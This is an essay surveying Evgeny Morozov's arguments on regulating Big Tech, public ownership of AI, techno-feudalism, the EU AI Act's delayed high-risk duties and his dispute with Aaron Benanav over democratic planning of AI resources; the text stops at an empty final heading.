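# Evgeny Morozov on AI regulation, public ownership and alternatives to Big Tech AI

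## Who is Evgeny Morozov, and why does he think regulating technology companies is not enough?

Evgeny Morozov is a writer on technology and politics. He comes from Salihorsk, in what was then Soviet Belarus, studied at the American University in Bulgaria and took a doctorate at Harvard. He made his name with two books. *The Net Delusion* (2011) attacked the idea that the digital age would bring democracy, a critique that Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) calls "prescient". *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) criticised what he called solutionism, the habit of treating political and social questions as technical problems to be solved with a product. He later founded The Syllabus, a service that recommends things to read, watch and hear, and moved towards political economy and history. Jacobin's *Evgeny Morozov* (2023) describes his nine-part podcast *The Santiago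 Boys*, about the engineers behind Cybersyn, the computer network that Salvador Allende's socialist government built in Chile to help run nationalised firms. A second podcast, *A Sense of Rebellion*, follows Warren Brodey, who mentored the technologist Nicholas Negroponte at MIT and later became a Maoist, as Morozov (2025) recalled when Brodey died at 101.

Morozov's older idea of solutionism helps to explain his later view of regulators. *The Imperfectionist*, a review of his second book in The New Atlantis, finds him most persuasive on politics. Governments are slow, opaque and often mediocre, and Silicon Valley executives mistake this for a malfunction. Morozov summarizes their outlook as "politics is out; technocracy is in". He makes a similar complaint about European regulation, that experts refine a procedure while nobody decides what the technology is for.

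### Regulate, break up or own

People who object to private power over AI mostly want regulation, break-up or public ownership. Regulators would leave the companies and their infrastructure in private hands but impose duties and prohibitions on them. In a break-up, governments would divide the largest companies so that smaller ones could compete. Under public ownership, a state, city or other public body would take over the data centres, data or models, or build its own.

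Eurozine's *Big Tech*, an overview of the debate, names a proponent of each position. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wants democracies to lead in regulating technology before authoritarian governments do. Matt Stoller, an American writer on monopoly, thinks regulatory tinkering will leave things as they are and wants the monopolies broken up. Morozov wants technology in public hands. A government could do all three at once, and Morozov would object only if it treated rules or smaller companies as the goal.

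### What rules leave in place

He set out the argument most fully in *Digital socialism*, a keynote he gave in Berlin on 30 October 2019 and published in Eurozine. The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, hosted the talk, and he directed his criticism at his own side. He argued that social democrats owed their best achievements to inventing institutions such as the welfare state, co-determination (seats for workers on company boards) and the public library. His favourite example is the library, which the public pays for and people can borrow from whatever their income. Nobody makes fifty libraries compete to see which gives the best result. In the market version he imagines, 25 companies would give readers Kindles and charge them by the word. He thinks such institutions also made society more efficient, so he is not asking anyone to give up efficiency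 for fairness.

A government needs some control over the infrastructure to invent something comparable for the digital economy, but private companies hold most of the data, AI and robotics that make it up. Investment helps keep this infrastructure in private hands. Morozov says that since the financial crisis, investors have been looking for returns of six or seven per cent, which they expect to find in technology companies. Much of this capital sits in funds set up by social democratic governments and organisations. The investments that pay many Europeans' pensions also finance Facebook, Google and Amazon, and privacy rules do not change that.

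AI is Morozov's main example. In 2019 he counted ten companies, five American and five Chinese, each spending ten to twelve billion dollars a year on AI research and all training their systems in the same skills, such as telling cats from dogs. He estimated that around ninety per cent of this spending was wasted, and said that a hundred companies spending two billion each would clearly do no better. He called AI "almost a classical public good", something to develop once and then share. Whoever ran it for the public could charge large companies a fee, small ones less, and campaigners and startups nothing.

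These figures are shaky. Morozov gives no source for the ninety per cent. He also assumes that a hundred smaller companies would together spend 200 billion dollars, against 100 to 120 billion for the original ten, so his assumptions already make break-up more expensive. His claim about public goods is partly right. Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing, but every answer takes chips and electricity that nobody else can use at that moment. A public AI service would therefore pay for every question, whereas a library pays nothing extra when one more person reads a book on its shelves.

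His objection to break-up does not depend on the arithmetic, though. In an interview with Sánchez Díez (2020) for the Spanish newspaper El Diario, he discussed the plans of Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, who were then candidates for the American presidency. He said they thought the right answer was to turn one big Google into ten smaller ones, which for a socialist it could not be. Ten Googles would still build whatever is profitable. In the published text of the Berlin speech, he says his agenda "does preclude" breaking up Big Tech, but a "not" is probably missing, because he goes on to allow that socialists may need a tactical alliance with liberals on this point.

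Nor does he reject regulation. He told the Berlin audience that Europeans do it very well and that they should applaud any social democrat who takes it up. What he called a myth was the hope that a "technocratic regulatory agenda" could get them out of the mess. In the interview with Sánchez Díez he was more specific about what each instrument misses:

- Privacy law, data protection and the right to be forgotten protect individuals, but legislators who stop there never question the business model, or Europe's dependence on the United States.
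- Antitrust fines came up when the interviewer remarked that they leave Google's surveillance and its income from people's data untouched. Morozov answered that it was a mistake to focus on this one company, and that Europe lacked a vision of how to organise society.
- Taxes would bring in some money at the margins. A century ago social democrats could tame capital with higher taxes and a shorter working day. Morozov doubts that this works on capital that is global, financial and digital.

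All of these rest on Morozov's claim that Google is not an unusually bad company. He says it does everything correctly as a capitalist company, and that politicians who blame Mark Zuckerberg or Bill Gates have found a convenient scapegoat. Punishing misconduct cannot help much if the trouble comes from the conduct that everyone expects of a company. He thought regulation would have to serve an openly political and economic purpose, and he could not see one in Europe.

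Co-determination, one of Morozov's own examples, makes this contrast less sharp than he needs it to be. It is itself a legal rule, which requires private companies to seat workers on their boards. Legislators can therefore shift some of the power over what gets made without changing who owns the companies. Morozov's complaint fits fines and data protection much better than it fits a law of that kind, and he doesn't explain in either the speech or the interview why co-determination would fail for AI companies.

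### The quarrel over techno-feudalism

It makes little sense to call Google a feudal lord if it behaves just as a capitalist company should, but many on the left do. Techno-feudalism is the thesis that large technology firms have replaced capitalism with a system of rents and dependence. Its best-known proponents include Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, and the French economist Cédric Durand. Morozov used such language around 2016, in newspaper columns and a talk, but dropped it when he came to think it analytically weak.

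The dispute is about how the powerful get their income. In the usual Marxist account, a feudal lord took part of the peasants' harvest by custom, law or the threat of violence, and had little reason to make them more productive. A capitalist hires people who must sell their labour to live, and competition forces the capitalist to keep investing. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, a 2022 essay for New Left Review, Morozov counts Google as capitalist because it produces a commodity, search results, and needs massive investment to produce it. He grants that technology firms also exploit patents, lock in their users and buy up challengers. But he argues that capitalists have always seized cheap labour, energy and raw materials alongside what they earned in the market, so this predation doesn't show that capitalism has ended.

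He adds that talk of digital lords makes states look weak. Silicon Valley rose with the help of American military spending, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt later led an advisory board to the Pentagon. Jacobin's introduction to a debate between Morozov and Durand says the technology billionaires at Donald Trump's second inauguration could be seen either as using the state for their own profit or as submitting to it. This matters for regulation because, if the American government backs these companies, a European regulator who takes on Google has to deal with that government too.

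Durand (2022), in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, answered that a platform's income looks more like a road toll than a price. A platform works better the more people use it, so its owner attracts users with free or cheap access. Once enough of them depend on it, the owner controls the connections between buyers, sellers and information, and can charge for them. Durand conceded that the firms invest and innovate, but thought they did so to build a monopoly of knowledge. He pointed to the concentration of profits in the United States, where companies at the 90th percentile made 2.1 times the median profit in the 1970s and more than six times by 2017. He also admitted that the matter "remains empirically uncertain", because it depends on whether income from appropriation exceeds income from capitalist exploitation, and nobody yet has the statistics to determine that.

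Morozov returned to the thesis in Le Monde diplomatique in August 2025 with new evidence. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were planning to put $320 billion into AI infrastructure that year, and AI companies were undercutting one another's prices. Durand (2025) replied in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* that feudal lords outspent one another too, on fortifications and wars. He looked instead at the whole economy. In Europe and the United States, net private investment collapsed after the 2008 crisis and has not recovered, and productivity growth has been falling since the mid-1990s. He argued that this is partly because other businesses now pay digital tribute.

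The productivity figures fit Durand's argument poorly, since the decline began before Google or Facebook existed. They don't invalidate Morozov's thesis, which is about how the largest companies behave, because those companies can compete hard while the economy stagnates. Durand claims the figures are enough to invalidate it, even though he grants that inequality, finance and government policy play a part in the decline. His argument about monopoly is stronger, because a company can compete fiercely with its rivals and still leave its customers without an alternative.

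Morozov argues that competition drives these companies, which suggests that governments cannot cure the problem by restoring it. He does not draw that conclusion at the end of the 2022 essay. He proposes no policy there, and warns only that by blaming feudalism the left risks "whitewashing" capitalism. Durand complains that this is the only political lesson in the 2025 article too. That is a little unfair, because Morozov also mocks some of the remedies that go with the feudal picture: cooperatives, central bank digital currencies and data portability (letting people take their data to another service). This mockery does not amount to a programme, though, and in Berlin he had named worker cooperatives among the groups he wanted considered as builders of alternatives. His case against relying on competition comes from the 2019 speech and the 2020 interview, and it does not depend on whether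 he is right about feudalism.

Durand gives regulators a larger role than Morozov does. Heavy regulation seems to him to have set China on a different path, and he wants rapid action against the technology giants before political institutions lose the capacity to act.

### The AI Act as a test

In Berlin, Morozov gave social democratic parties three or four years at most to find their own agenda for technology. In those years the European Union wrote more rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, after both the speech and the interview, so the Act is a test of his argument that he did not devise.

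Defenders of the European approach have a serious case. Social Europe's *Move fast and break Big Tech's power*, written when the EU's laws on digital services and markets were still proposals, argues that only a bloc at least the size of Europe can regulate such companies. The European Commission's *AI Act* page adds that the Act addresses the risks of AI and positions Europe to lead. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, face the strictest requirements short of a ban.

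For stand-alone systems, those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that in June the Council gave final approval to an amendment that moves the date to 2 December 2027. The Act will not take full effect until 2028.

This fits Morozov's argument fairly well. Legislators gave in and delayed the high-risk duties before they took effect. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that they spoke of simplification, lighter burdens and Europe's competitiveness. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay. Even if the duties had begun on time, the same companies would still own the same data centres and choose what to build with them.

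The delay can be read in a way that favours regulation. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the official reason was to get the necessary standards and support in place first, and that legislators kept the main provisions. The same amendment bans "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. It also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide. Companies still had to tell customers, from August 2026, when they were dealing with a chatbot. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry got what it wanted.

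The delay on its own is weak evidence for either side. Politicians who cannot keep to a compliance deadline would find it even harder to finance and run public AI against opposition from the same companies. Morozov recognized this difficulty when he told Sánchez Díez that Volkswagen and the Spanish bank BBVA would be shut out of markets abroad if Europe closed its own to Google. A public AI service that screened job applicants would also need the rules that Brussels has postponed.

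The Act does support a narrower claim of his. The ban on nudifiers shows that regulation can limit what companies build by prohibiting a kind of product. But the Act's duties and bans apply to systems that somebody else has chosen to make, and they give no public body the means to commission a useful system that no company expects to profit from.

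## What has he proposed in place of Big Tech's AI?

Between 2015 and 2024, Morozov's proposed alternatives to Big Tech shifted from data ownership to the planning of production and then to the purpose of computers, and they became harder to turn into law.

### Data that nobody can sell

In a 2015 interview with New Left Review, *Socialize the Data Centres*, Morozov said he no longer spent much time looking for better ways to regulate Google and Facebook. He asked instead who should own the infrastructure and the data running through it. He thought both companies were probably natural monopolies. Every search helps Google improve, and a service that knows your email and location as well as your searches can make better predictions about all of them. Users are therefore better off with one provider than with two hundred. The provider could be a private corporation or, as he preferred, "some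 federated, publicly-run set of services".

Despite the interview's title, Morozov explains how to socialise the data but hardly mentions the buildings that house it. Legislators would change the legal status of data so that it belonged to citizens and no company could own it. Citizens could share it within a neighbourhood or a city but could not sell it. Companies could build products on it, but they would pay a licence fee and see only some of its attributes. His example is public transport that adapts to where people are. Under such a licence, a bus operator might learn how many people want to leave a district at seven in the morning, without seeing a record of anyone's movements.

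The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had proposed that people own and sell their data. Morozov rejected this because he expected people to become obsessed with making money from their thoughts and emotions. He wanted the state to pass and enforce the new law but otherwise stay out as far as possible. He thought the left's idea of the commons might help with the rest. In a speech that June, *Digital Technologies And The Future Of Data Capitalism*, he added that connected devices might help small communities manage shared resources better.

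Morozov assumed that the companies drew their power mainly from data rather than algorithms. This was plausible for search and advertising but is less so for generative AI, whose developers trained their models largely on text from the open web and now outspend everyone else on chips and data centers. A law that took personal data off the market would do little to reduce that advantage.

### Planning without a central planner

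The interview left open how people would plan together once they held the data. Morozov addressed this question in a 2019 essay for New Left Review, *Digital Socialism? The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*.

The socialist calculation debate began in the 1920s, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialists could not run an economy without market prices. Without them, he said, planners could not tell whether steel was worth more in a bridge or in a tractor. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, answered that a Central Planning Board could set the prices of inputs while factory managers found the right price for their products by trial and error. Many people thought Lange's side had won until Friedrich Hayek published an essay on knowledge in 1945. Hayek argued that planners never have the data they need, because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing.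 If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without hearing about the mine.

Morozov accepts much of this. But he points out that manufacturers know how to respond to a rise in the price of tin only because they are all trying to cut costs and make a profit. They also depend on knowledge that prices don't contain, such as reputations, advertising and news. So prices do only part of the coordinating. Digital platforms now collect much of the other information, including what people search for, how they rate a seller and what they will probably want next. He calls the technology that collects and uses these signals "feedback infrastructure". Uber uses it to run a market in taxi rides, but Morozov thinks people who are not trading could use it too.

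A public platform might match people who have a problem with people who can solve it, much as hackathons bring programmers together with charities. It might also allocate things that nobody is allowed to sell. The economist Alvin Roth has worked on ways to match organ donors with patients without prices. For the economy as a whole, Morozov turns to Daniel Saros, an American economist whose *Information Technology and Socialist Construction* he calls "unjustly neglected".

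Saros's scheme centres on a General Catalogue, something between Amazon and Google, in which worker-run firms called worker councils list their goods. Suppose that one council presses olive oil and the harvest is poor. With invented figures, and with the simplest rule for sharing a shortage, a production cycle would go like this:

1. Before the cycle begins, 1,000 households register how much oil they want, 6,000 litres in all. Ana asks for eight litres and Ben for four.
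2. The council expects some people to buy oil without registering, so it plans to make 6,300 litres. It registers its own need for olives and bottles in the Catalogue.
3. The harvest fails, and the council makes only 4,500 litres. Each household may buy three quarters of what it registered, which gives Ana six litres and Ben three.
4. The council picks a price that should clear its stock before the next cycle. Its members gain nothing from a higher price, because their pay doesn't depend on sales or profits. In a year of weak demand they could give the oil away.
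5. Ana and Ben pay out of a basic income that everyone receives, topped up by bonuses. People earn one bonus for keeping to what they registered and another for buying less than the average, which Ben does. Good customer ratings earn the council's members a bonus as well.

Under this sharing rule, Ana could get more oil in a bad year by asking for sixteen litres. Only the bonuses discourage this, so somebody has to set them high enough to keep people honest. Somebody also has to judge how scarce glass is when oil and medicine makers both want bottles. Saros concedes that administrators and scientists would keep some of the bureaucrat's old role, and Morozov grants that the plan has gaps.

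*From critique of economics to the primacy of social struggles in contemporary planning debates*, an article in Momentum Quarterly, argues that Morozov's non-market institutions are really markets in the neoclassical sense. The olive oil partly fits this description, since it has a price and people buy it. But the price does not affect what the producers earn, which is a large departure from any existing market. A bigger difficulty is that Morozov says the left can do almost none of this while technology giants own the feedback infrastructure, but does not say how the left would take it from them.

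Morozov later said that by 2020 he had given up on better planning tools. Saros's scheme would also fit badly with Morozov's 2024 essay, because the scheme rewards people for knowing in advance what they want, and the essay's hero doesn't know what he wants.

### What AI might have been

That essay, *The AI We Deserve* (2024), opened a forum in Boston Review. In it, Morozov divides the critics of AI into realists and refuseniks. The realists accept the technology roughly as it is and want to govern it better, through political oversight, transparency, open-source models or public-sector services. The refuseniks think AI's Cold War origins have tainted it beyond repair. Morozov objects that both treat existing AI as the only kind there could be. He wonders what computer scientists might have built if they hadn't been paid to fight the Cold War.

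Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw developed the General Problem Solver in 1957 with support from the RAND Corporation. It worked best when someone had already set the goal and the rules. The Perceptron, an early neural network, was meant among other things to find enemy targets in satellite images. Simon had tried to build a science of public administration before he turned to a science of intelligence, and Morozov thinks it is no coincidence that early AI resembled a diligent office clerk. He calls the corporations, government agencies and armed forces behind early AI the Efficiency Lobby.

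This history explains the programs of the 1950s better than it explains current AI. Morozov himself says that language models have no built-in purpose and are well suited to experiment. He objects that companies sell them to isolated consumers, which is an argument about business and would hold whatever the Pentagon had done.

Morozov finds his alternative in a posthumous 1953 essay by Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist. Storm contrasted design, which starts with a goal and then looks for materials, with what he called eolithism, after eoliths, the stones that early humans supposedly picked up and used as tools. In eolithism, a man strolls through a field of stones with no goal in mind until he notices one that might make a spearhead. If the spearhead goes wrong, he can turn the stone into something else.

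Morozov builds his idea of ecological intelligence on this, though in Boston Review he mostly calls it ecological reason. People revise their aims as they deal with things and one another, and what they see in an object depends on the life they lead. He doesn't believe a machine can have this kind of intelligence, because it has no life to shape what it sees. But a machine could help people exercise their own ecological intelligence.

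His own example is a language-learning app. A feature of one AI service made him wonder whether he could link the service to two others. He cannot code, so ChatGPT wrote the program, and in an afternoon he had an app that produces stories full of the words he keeps forgetting. He was delighted but also uneasy. One of the services cost $99 a month, and thousands of other learners were presumably paying to generate much the same sentences. OpenAI has no reason to encourage learners to reuse one another's sentences, since it charges for every query. In practice, then, ecological intelligence would mean tools that people can repurpose cheaply and whose results they can pool.

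### The lab on the wharf

A group in Boston had already tried to build technology on Storm's idea. Morozov's essay mentions the group's Environmental Ecology Lab but not Warren Brodey, the central figure of his podcast. According to Monoskop's *Warren Brodey*, Brodey gave up his psychiatric practice in 1964 for cybernetics at MIT, and later coined the term "soft architecture" for the design of intelligent environments. The podcast's website, A Sense of Rebellion, identifies Brodey's partners as Avery Johnson, an heir to the Palmolive fortune, and Peter Oser, a great-grandson of John D. Rockefeller. Oser paid for the lab.

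Its members wanted technology that did not serve a fixed objective, and they refused to work with the Efficiency Lobby. In Morozov's view, they failed because they also took no practical steps towards a political alternative. Nicholas Negroponte, who admired their ideas, was willing to take money from corporations and the Pentagon, and he used it to found the MIT Media Lab. Morozov says playfulness gradually became a selling point for gadgets there. The two camps were not entirely separate, though, as Monoskop notes that Brodey first paid for his work at MIT by consulting for a NASA research centre.

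Morozov prefers the Latin Americans of the early 1970s, who began with politics. Besides Chile's Cybersyn, he describes the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky, who wanted to use computers to simulate whole styles of development, from "authoritarian" to "people-centric". Citizens could then compare what each would cost and choose one. Some cities do something similar on a small scale, using statistical software to show residents the consequences of different budgets.

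### What the essay leaves out

Morozov asks for "public, solidarity-based, and socialized infrastructural alternatives". He wants prototypes and institutional reforms to prove that these alternatives can work, and a research programme on ecological intelligence that looks beyond language models. The effort would have to be national or even regional, and part of a radical political project. The nearest American precedent he can find is the New Deal's support for artists.

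He does not name an agency to run any of this, give a budget, or say who would own the models or choose among the prototypes. His earlier proposals were more specific about money. Under the 2015 scheme, companies would have paid licence fees for data, and under the one he described in Berlin, they would have paid to use public AI.

Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes on technology and finance, came closest to filling this gap in the Boston Review forum. He proposed taxing venture capitalists' gains more heavily, ending their access to pension funds, and creating a National Investment Authority to put public equity into public projects. Ending that access would deal directly with the pension money Morozov had complained about in Berlin. Morozov replied that such reforms were important but that the purpose of the technology was more fundamental.

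### Objections and replies

Several respondents thought Morozov had been unfair to problem solving. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, pointed out that his app had the explicit goal of learning languages. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist whose work Morozov discusses in the essay, thought the carefree wanderer left out people's concern for one another. Winograd did not want to replace uncaring efficient machines with uncaring playful ones.

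Morozov answered that they had misread him. He said the wanderer does have long-term projects, which is why a stone can look like a spearhead, and that care is central to how people find meaning in things. He wanted a different project that would use some of the same technologies as AI to develop people's moral reasoning, political imagination and taste. He was not asking for AI, playful or otherwise. This position is better than the one his critics attacked, but it weakens his contrast, because if ecological intelligence includes solving problems for the sake of one's own projects, much ordinary chatbot use already qualifies.

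Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, disputed Morozov's account of the history, pointing out that the Pentagon also paid for the research behind personal computing and the internet, under the programme officer J. C. R. Licklider. According to Tang, the Pentagon narrowed its focus to weapons after Congress, under pressure from opponents of the Vietnam War, stopped it from funding basic research. Tang thought a less confrontational path was possible and cited India Stack, a set of public digital systems that has brought payments and services to more than a hundred million farmers without bank accounts.

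Morozov replied that India Stack mainly helps Indian capitalists avoid paying tribute to Silicon Valley. He also dismissed the Japanese factories that Tang admired as hierarchical workplaces run for productivity. He did not answer the point about Licklider, which is the most awkward for him because it suggests that military money can support open-ended research. But that point does not defend early AI against his criticism, because Simon and his colleagues wrote their goal-driven program more than a decade before Congress intervened.

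The hardest objections were about politics. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, thought Morozov started from a faith in technology's power to liberate. They would start from the people the industry has shut out, such as critical researchers and organised workers. Morozov denied having this faith and said he had chosen the Latin American cases to show that good ideas about technology fail without a political movement.

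Winograd asked what that movement would be today. Morozov proposed a non-capitalist path of development, inspired by dependency theory, which holds that rich countries keep poorer ones subordinate through trade and technology. The path would differ between countries such as Kenya and the United States, and he admitted that what to do about the United States was "no easy question". Winograd had also warned that today's governments might control AI no better than companies do. Morozov did not respond to that warning, although any public alternative depends on governments doing better.

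### Public AI

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have a more modest plan that a government could begin now. They share much of Morozov's criticism of corporate control. A few companies decide in secret what data goes into their models and which values the models reflect, so the public has no good reason to trust them. Meta did not disclose the training data even for its supposedly open models. Schneier and Sanders want democratic governments and civil society groups to build their own models as a public good, to counterbalance the corporate ones. They point to BLOOM, which a research collaboration trained on public computers with openly licensed data and code, and to SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for Southeast Asian languages.

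*How to build AI for democracy* (2025), an extract from their book, urges governments to regulate the companies and also support public models as an alternative. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) quotes their admission that the American government is no "perfect beacon of transparency", though they consider leaving AI to Silicon Valley the greater risk. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier accepts that the plan needs competent and faithful administrators. The plan at least addresses Winograd's worry, since voters can remove a government but not Meta's board.

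Morozov wanted something very similar in 2019, when he told a Berlin audience that AI should be developed once and shared. By 2024 he counted public-sector services among the realists' remedies. He no longer thought it was enough to put the same technology in public hands, though he had not turned against public ownership.

West and Kak give Morozov some support. They argue in the forum that the industry's benchmarks now define what counts as progress in AI, so many public projects end up making only minor changes to what companies are doing. Schneier and Sanders themselves praise corporate models for raising their scores on one such benchmark, a multiple-choice science test, from about 30 to 78 per cent in roughly two years. A public laboratory that tried to keep pace would need to train new models constantly, at great expense, and would end up with much the same assistant as OpenAI's, only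 more open and accountable. Schneier and Sanders would count that as a success, but Morozov would want citizens to decide first whether they needed such an assistant.

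## Would public ownership of AI be enough? The dispute with Aaron Benanav

Citizens need some way to decide what their economy builds before they can decide whether they need an assistant like OpenAI's. In *Socialism After AI*, a December 2025 essay for the online magazine The Ideas Letter, Morozov disputed many socialists' assumption that public ownership would let citizens make that first decision. Socialists usually want to regulate the platforms, tax their windfalls, nationalise the leading firms or connect their models to a planning system. Morozov thinks all these plans rest on the idea that technology is neutral and is misused because it has the wrong owner.

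### What a new owner would inherit

AI companies have already made many choices that a public owner would inherit. Product teams chose to make the chatbot feel like someone to talk to rather than like a library, which encourages people to use it in certain ways and grow attached to it. The companies keep their general-purpose models closed, run them in distant data centres and charge by use. Their safety filters reflect a particular view of what is polite or risky. If a government nationalised one of these companies and changed nothing else, people would go on using the same product.

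Morozov draws some historical support from David Noble, who studied factory automation. Noble found that when manufacturers could automate in several ways, they chose the ones that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even if this made the factory less efficient.

This is a good argument against stopping at nationalisation, but not against nationalisation as a first step. A public owner could publish the model or drop the chat format, which a private owner has less reason to do. Charging by use is also less specific to capitalism than Morozov suggests, since a public service would also need some way to ration its computing capacity.

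Morozov's other argument is that the public can't settle its values first and then build AI to match, because people form the values by which they would judge AI partly by using it. Suppose a school wants an AI system that discourages cheating. After pupils have drafted every essay with a chatbot for a few years, their teachers may see some of this as ordinary writing rather than cheating. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, and product teams and millions of users are working out what that means for teaching or friendship as they go along. More participation would not solve this problem, because the technology has already influenced everyone who would take part.

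### An economy with two kinds of money

Morozov applies these arguments to a detailed plan by Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University. Benanav wants a "multi-criterial" economy that pursues several goals at once, such as sustainability, good work, free time and care. He thinks people have to choose between these goals politically, because no formula can convert cleaner rivers into shorter working hours. He describes the institutions for this in *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (2025), the Spanish edition of the second of two essays for New Left Review.

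The plan depends on two digital currencies that can't be exchanged for each other. People spend credits, which they receive as a basic income and as pay for work, while firms spend points. When customers buy bread, their credits disappear, and the bakery receives points according to its share of consumer spending. It spends these points on flour, premises and labour, but it doesn't set the bakers' wages, which Technical Associations, bodies resembling guilds or trade unions, pay in credits. Points that the bakery doesn't spend eventually expire, so its workers can't take them home or save them up for a second bakery.

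To expand, the bakery would apply to its sector's Investment Board, made up of elected representatives of workers, consumers and communities, along with technical experts. The Board's staff check the proposals' costs, and its members vote on which to fund. The whole electorate decides how many points go to investment. In Benanav's illustration, voters give 15 per cent to investment, 25 per cent each to public services and consumer goods, 20 per cent to associations and 15 per cent to administration. For changes that involve many sectors, such as a four-day week, special committees can cover the costs of projects that the Boards approve.

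The Data Matrix is an open record of purchases, production, and social and ecological data. Everyone can consult it, but it has no decision-making power. A neighbourhood group could use it to forecast what would happen if the Board for housing paid for denser public housing.

Benanav also sets aside a Free Sector for art, science, religion and politics. Everyone receives the same number of "free points" to give to groups they like. These groups can rent rooms and equipment without first justifying their work to a Board, but they must rely on volunteers.

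### Many experiments instead of one board

Morozov objects that values in this plan come from outside production. Citizens and the Free Sector form them, Investment Boards apply them, and the technology carries them out. He imagines a Board that requires AI systems to be fair, respect privacy, save energy and promote well-being. He calls the result "woke AI by democratic mandate", and expects people would still feel that someone had designed it without consulting them. Morozov thinks people mocked the image generators into which some companies had tried to hard-code diversity because diversity was a fixed setting, when it should have come from changes in how people live.

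Morozov would rather have many municipal, cooperative and movement-based AI projects alongside the corporate giants. A city could maintain open models trained on public documents and local knowledge, and schools, clinics and housing offices could use them under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists could build models for endangered languages and regional cultures from material their communities care about. People would live with these systems for a while, then change or abandon them. He wants institutions that make this possible "at scale, with real resources".

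He would judge the projects by whether they extend what people can do. A tool that lets teachers and pupils work in their own dialect would do well, and one that turns people into passive consumers would do badly, however efficient it was. The test is reasonable, but it rests on a value chosen in advance, and someone would have to apply it before renewing a project's funding.

### Who pays for the school's AI?

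The Ideas Letter published Benanav's rebuttal, *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, in 2026. He complains that Morozov never explains who would divide limited resources among the projects. In Benanav's system, a school could try out existing AI tools without asking anyone, using its own staff time and operating budget. But a new application for a whole district, with its own hardware and technicians, might need 20 to 30 million points, out of perhaps 100 million that the education sector had to invest that year.

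Suppose, with invented figures, that the application costs 25 million, insulating schools costs 45 million and building nurseries costs 40 million. The total of 110 million exceeds the budget, so at least one proposal has to be reduced or postponed. In Benanav's plan, the education Board decides this by a vote, and voters can later replace its members. Morozov doesn't say who would decide.

Morozov answered in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, published in the same issue. He said he was not an enemy of collective control, since he had asked for institutions and real resources. He also argued that history shapes what people consider scarce and which uses they see as competing. Sometimes, he said, the most radical thing to do is create a new situation in which the dilemma no longer applies.

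Benanav is right about allocation, and neither reply answers him. The dilemma would disappear if a small model ran well enough on computers the district already owns, but the Board has to settle this year's budget before anyone knows whether it does. Morozov's demand for real resources makes the question of allocation harder to avoid, because the same chips and technicians cannot serve every city at once. Capitalists also have people who decide such things, and Morozov himself jokes about AI executives talking the rulers of Saudi Arabia into billion-dollar cheques.

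Benanav's plan has room for some of what Morozov wants. The archivists could build their endangered-language model in the Free Sector if they found enough donors and did not need paid staff. Boards also reserve points for new firms. Only the city-wide model would clearly need a vote.

One of Benanav's premises is out of date. He wrote that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, "remain undelivered". In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*). Agents are still uneven at office work. When the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,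 November 2026).

The allocation argument does not depend on the premise. If agents are useful, more schools and clinics will want them, and the Boards will have more claims to choose between. Cheap agents could also let a school build for itself what once required a district project, so the Board would not have to vote on it. The premise matters more to Benanav's view that green energy is a better candidate than AI for a technological revolution. He can still cite the falling cost of solar, wind and batteries, but he can no longer count undelivered agents against AI.

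### Can a Board learn what people value?

Benanav has a good answer to the circularity argument as well. Having a child or moving to another country also changes what people want, yet nobody concludes that they cannot make such decisions sensibly. In his plan, people choose between rival projects, see what happens and revise their priorities. Circularity is a reason to make decisions reversible, but it does not show that better procedures are useless.

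Morozov doubts that the plan works this way. He says the New Left Review essays describe how values shape the economy, but not how people discover new values while producing things. He also notes that Benanav's rebuttal never mentions the Free Sector, which the essays had described as a creator of values.

Morozov is right about that omission, but he overstates the rest of his criticism. In Benanav's second essay, a group of care workers rejects the usual time-and-motion studies and has the Data Matrix record interviews and close descriptions of their work instead. Technical Associations argue about what counts as good work in their fields, and committees that evaluate investments report effects nobody expected. In each case, people learn something from production and use it to change how others judge production. Benanav does provide for such lessons, though he says little about how people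 would use them to win over a hostile majority.

The two also accuse each other of misreading. Benanav said Morozov had claimed that society must fix its values before the Boards can act. Morozov can point to his own essay, where he wrote that Benanav "insists that values are not fixed". He is less convincing when he denies having said that the Boards would hold back innovation. He says his complaint was about alienation: the further a value travels from the people who fought for it, the less it means to the people who live with it. But he also warned in his first essay that Benanav's system might steer without inventing anything, so Benanav had some reason to defend the system on that point.

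Benanav did not answer the complaint about alienation. His plan reduces alienation somewhat, because people who use public services help evaluate them and vote on how they should develop. A pupil could still end up with an AI tutor whose settings reflect a majority she disagrees with, but the same could happen in Morozov's city model if residents set the rules and some are outvoted.

### Does efficiency still rule the firms?

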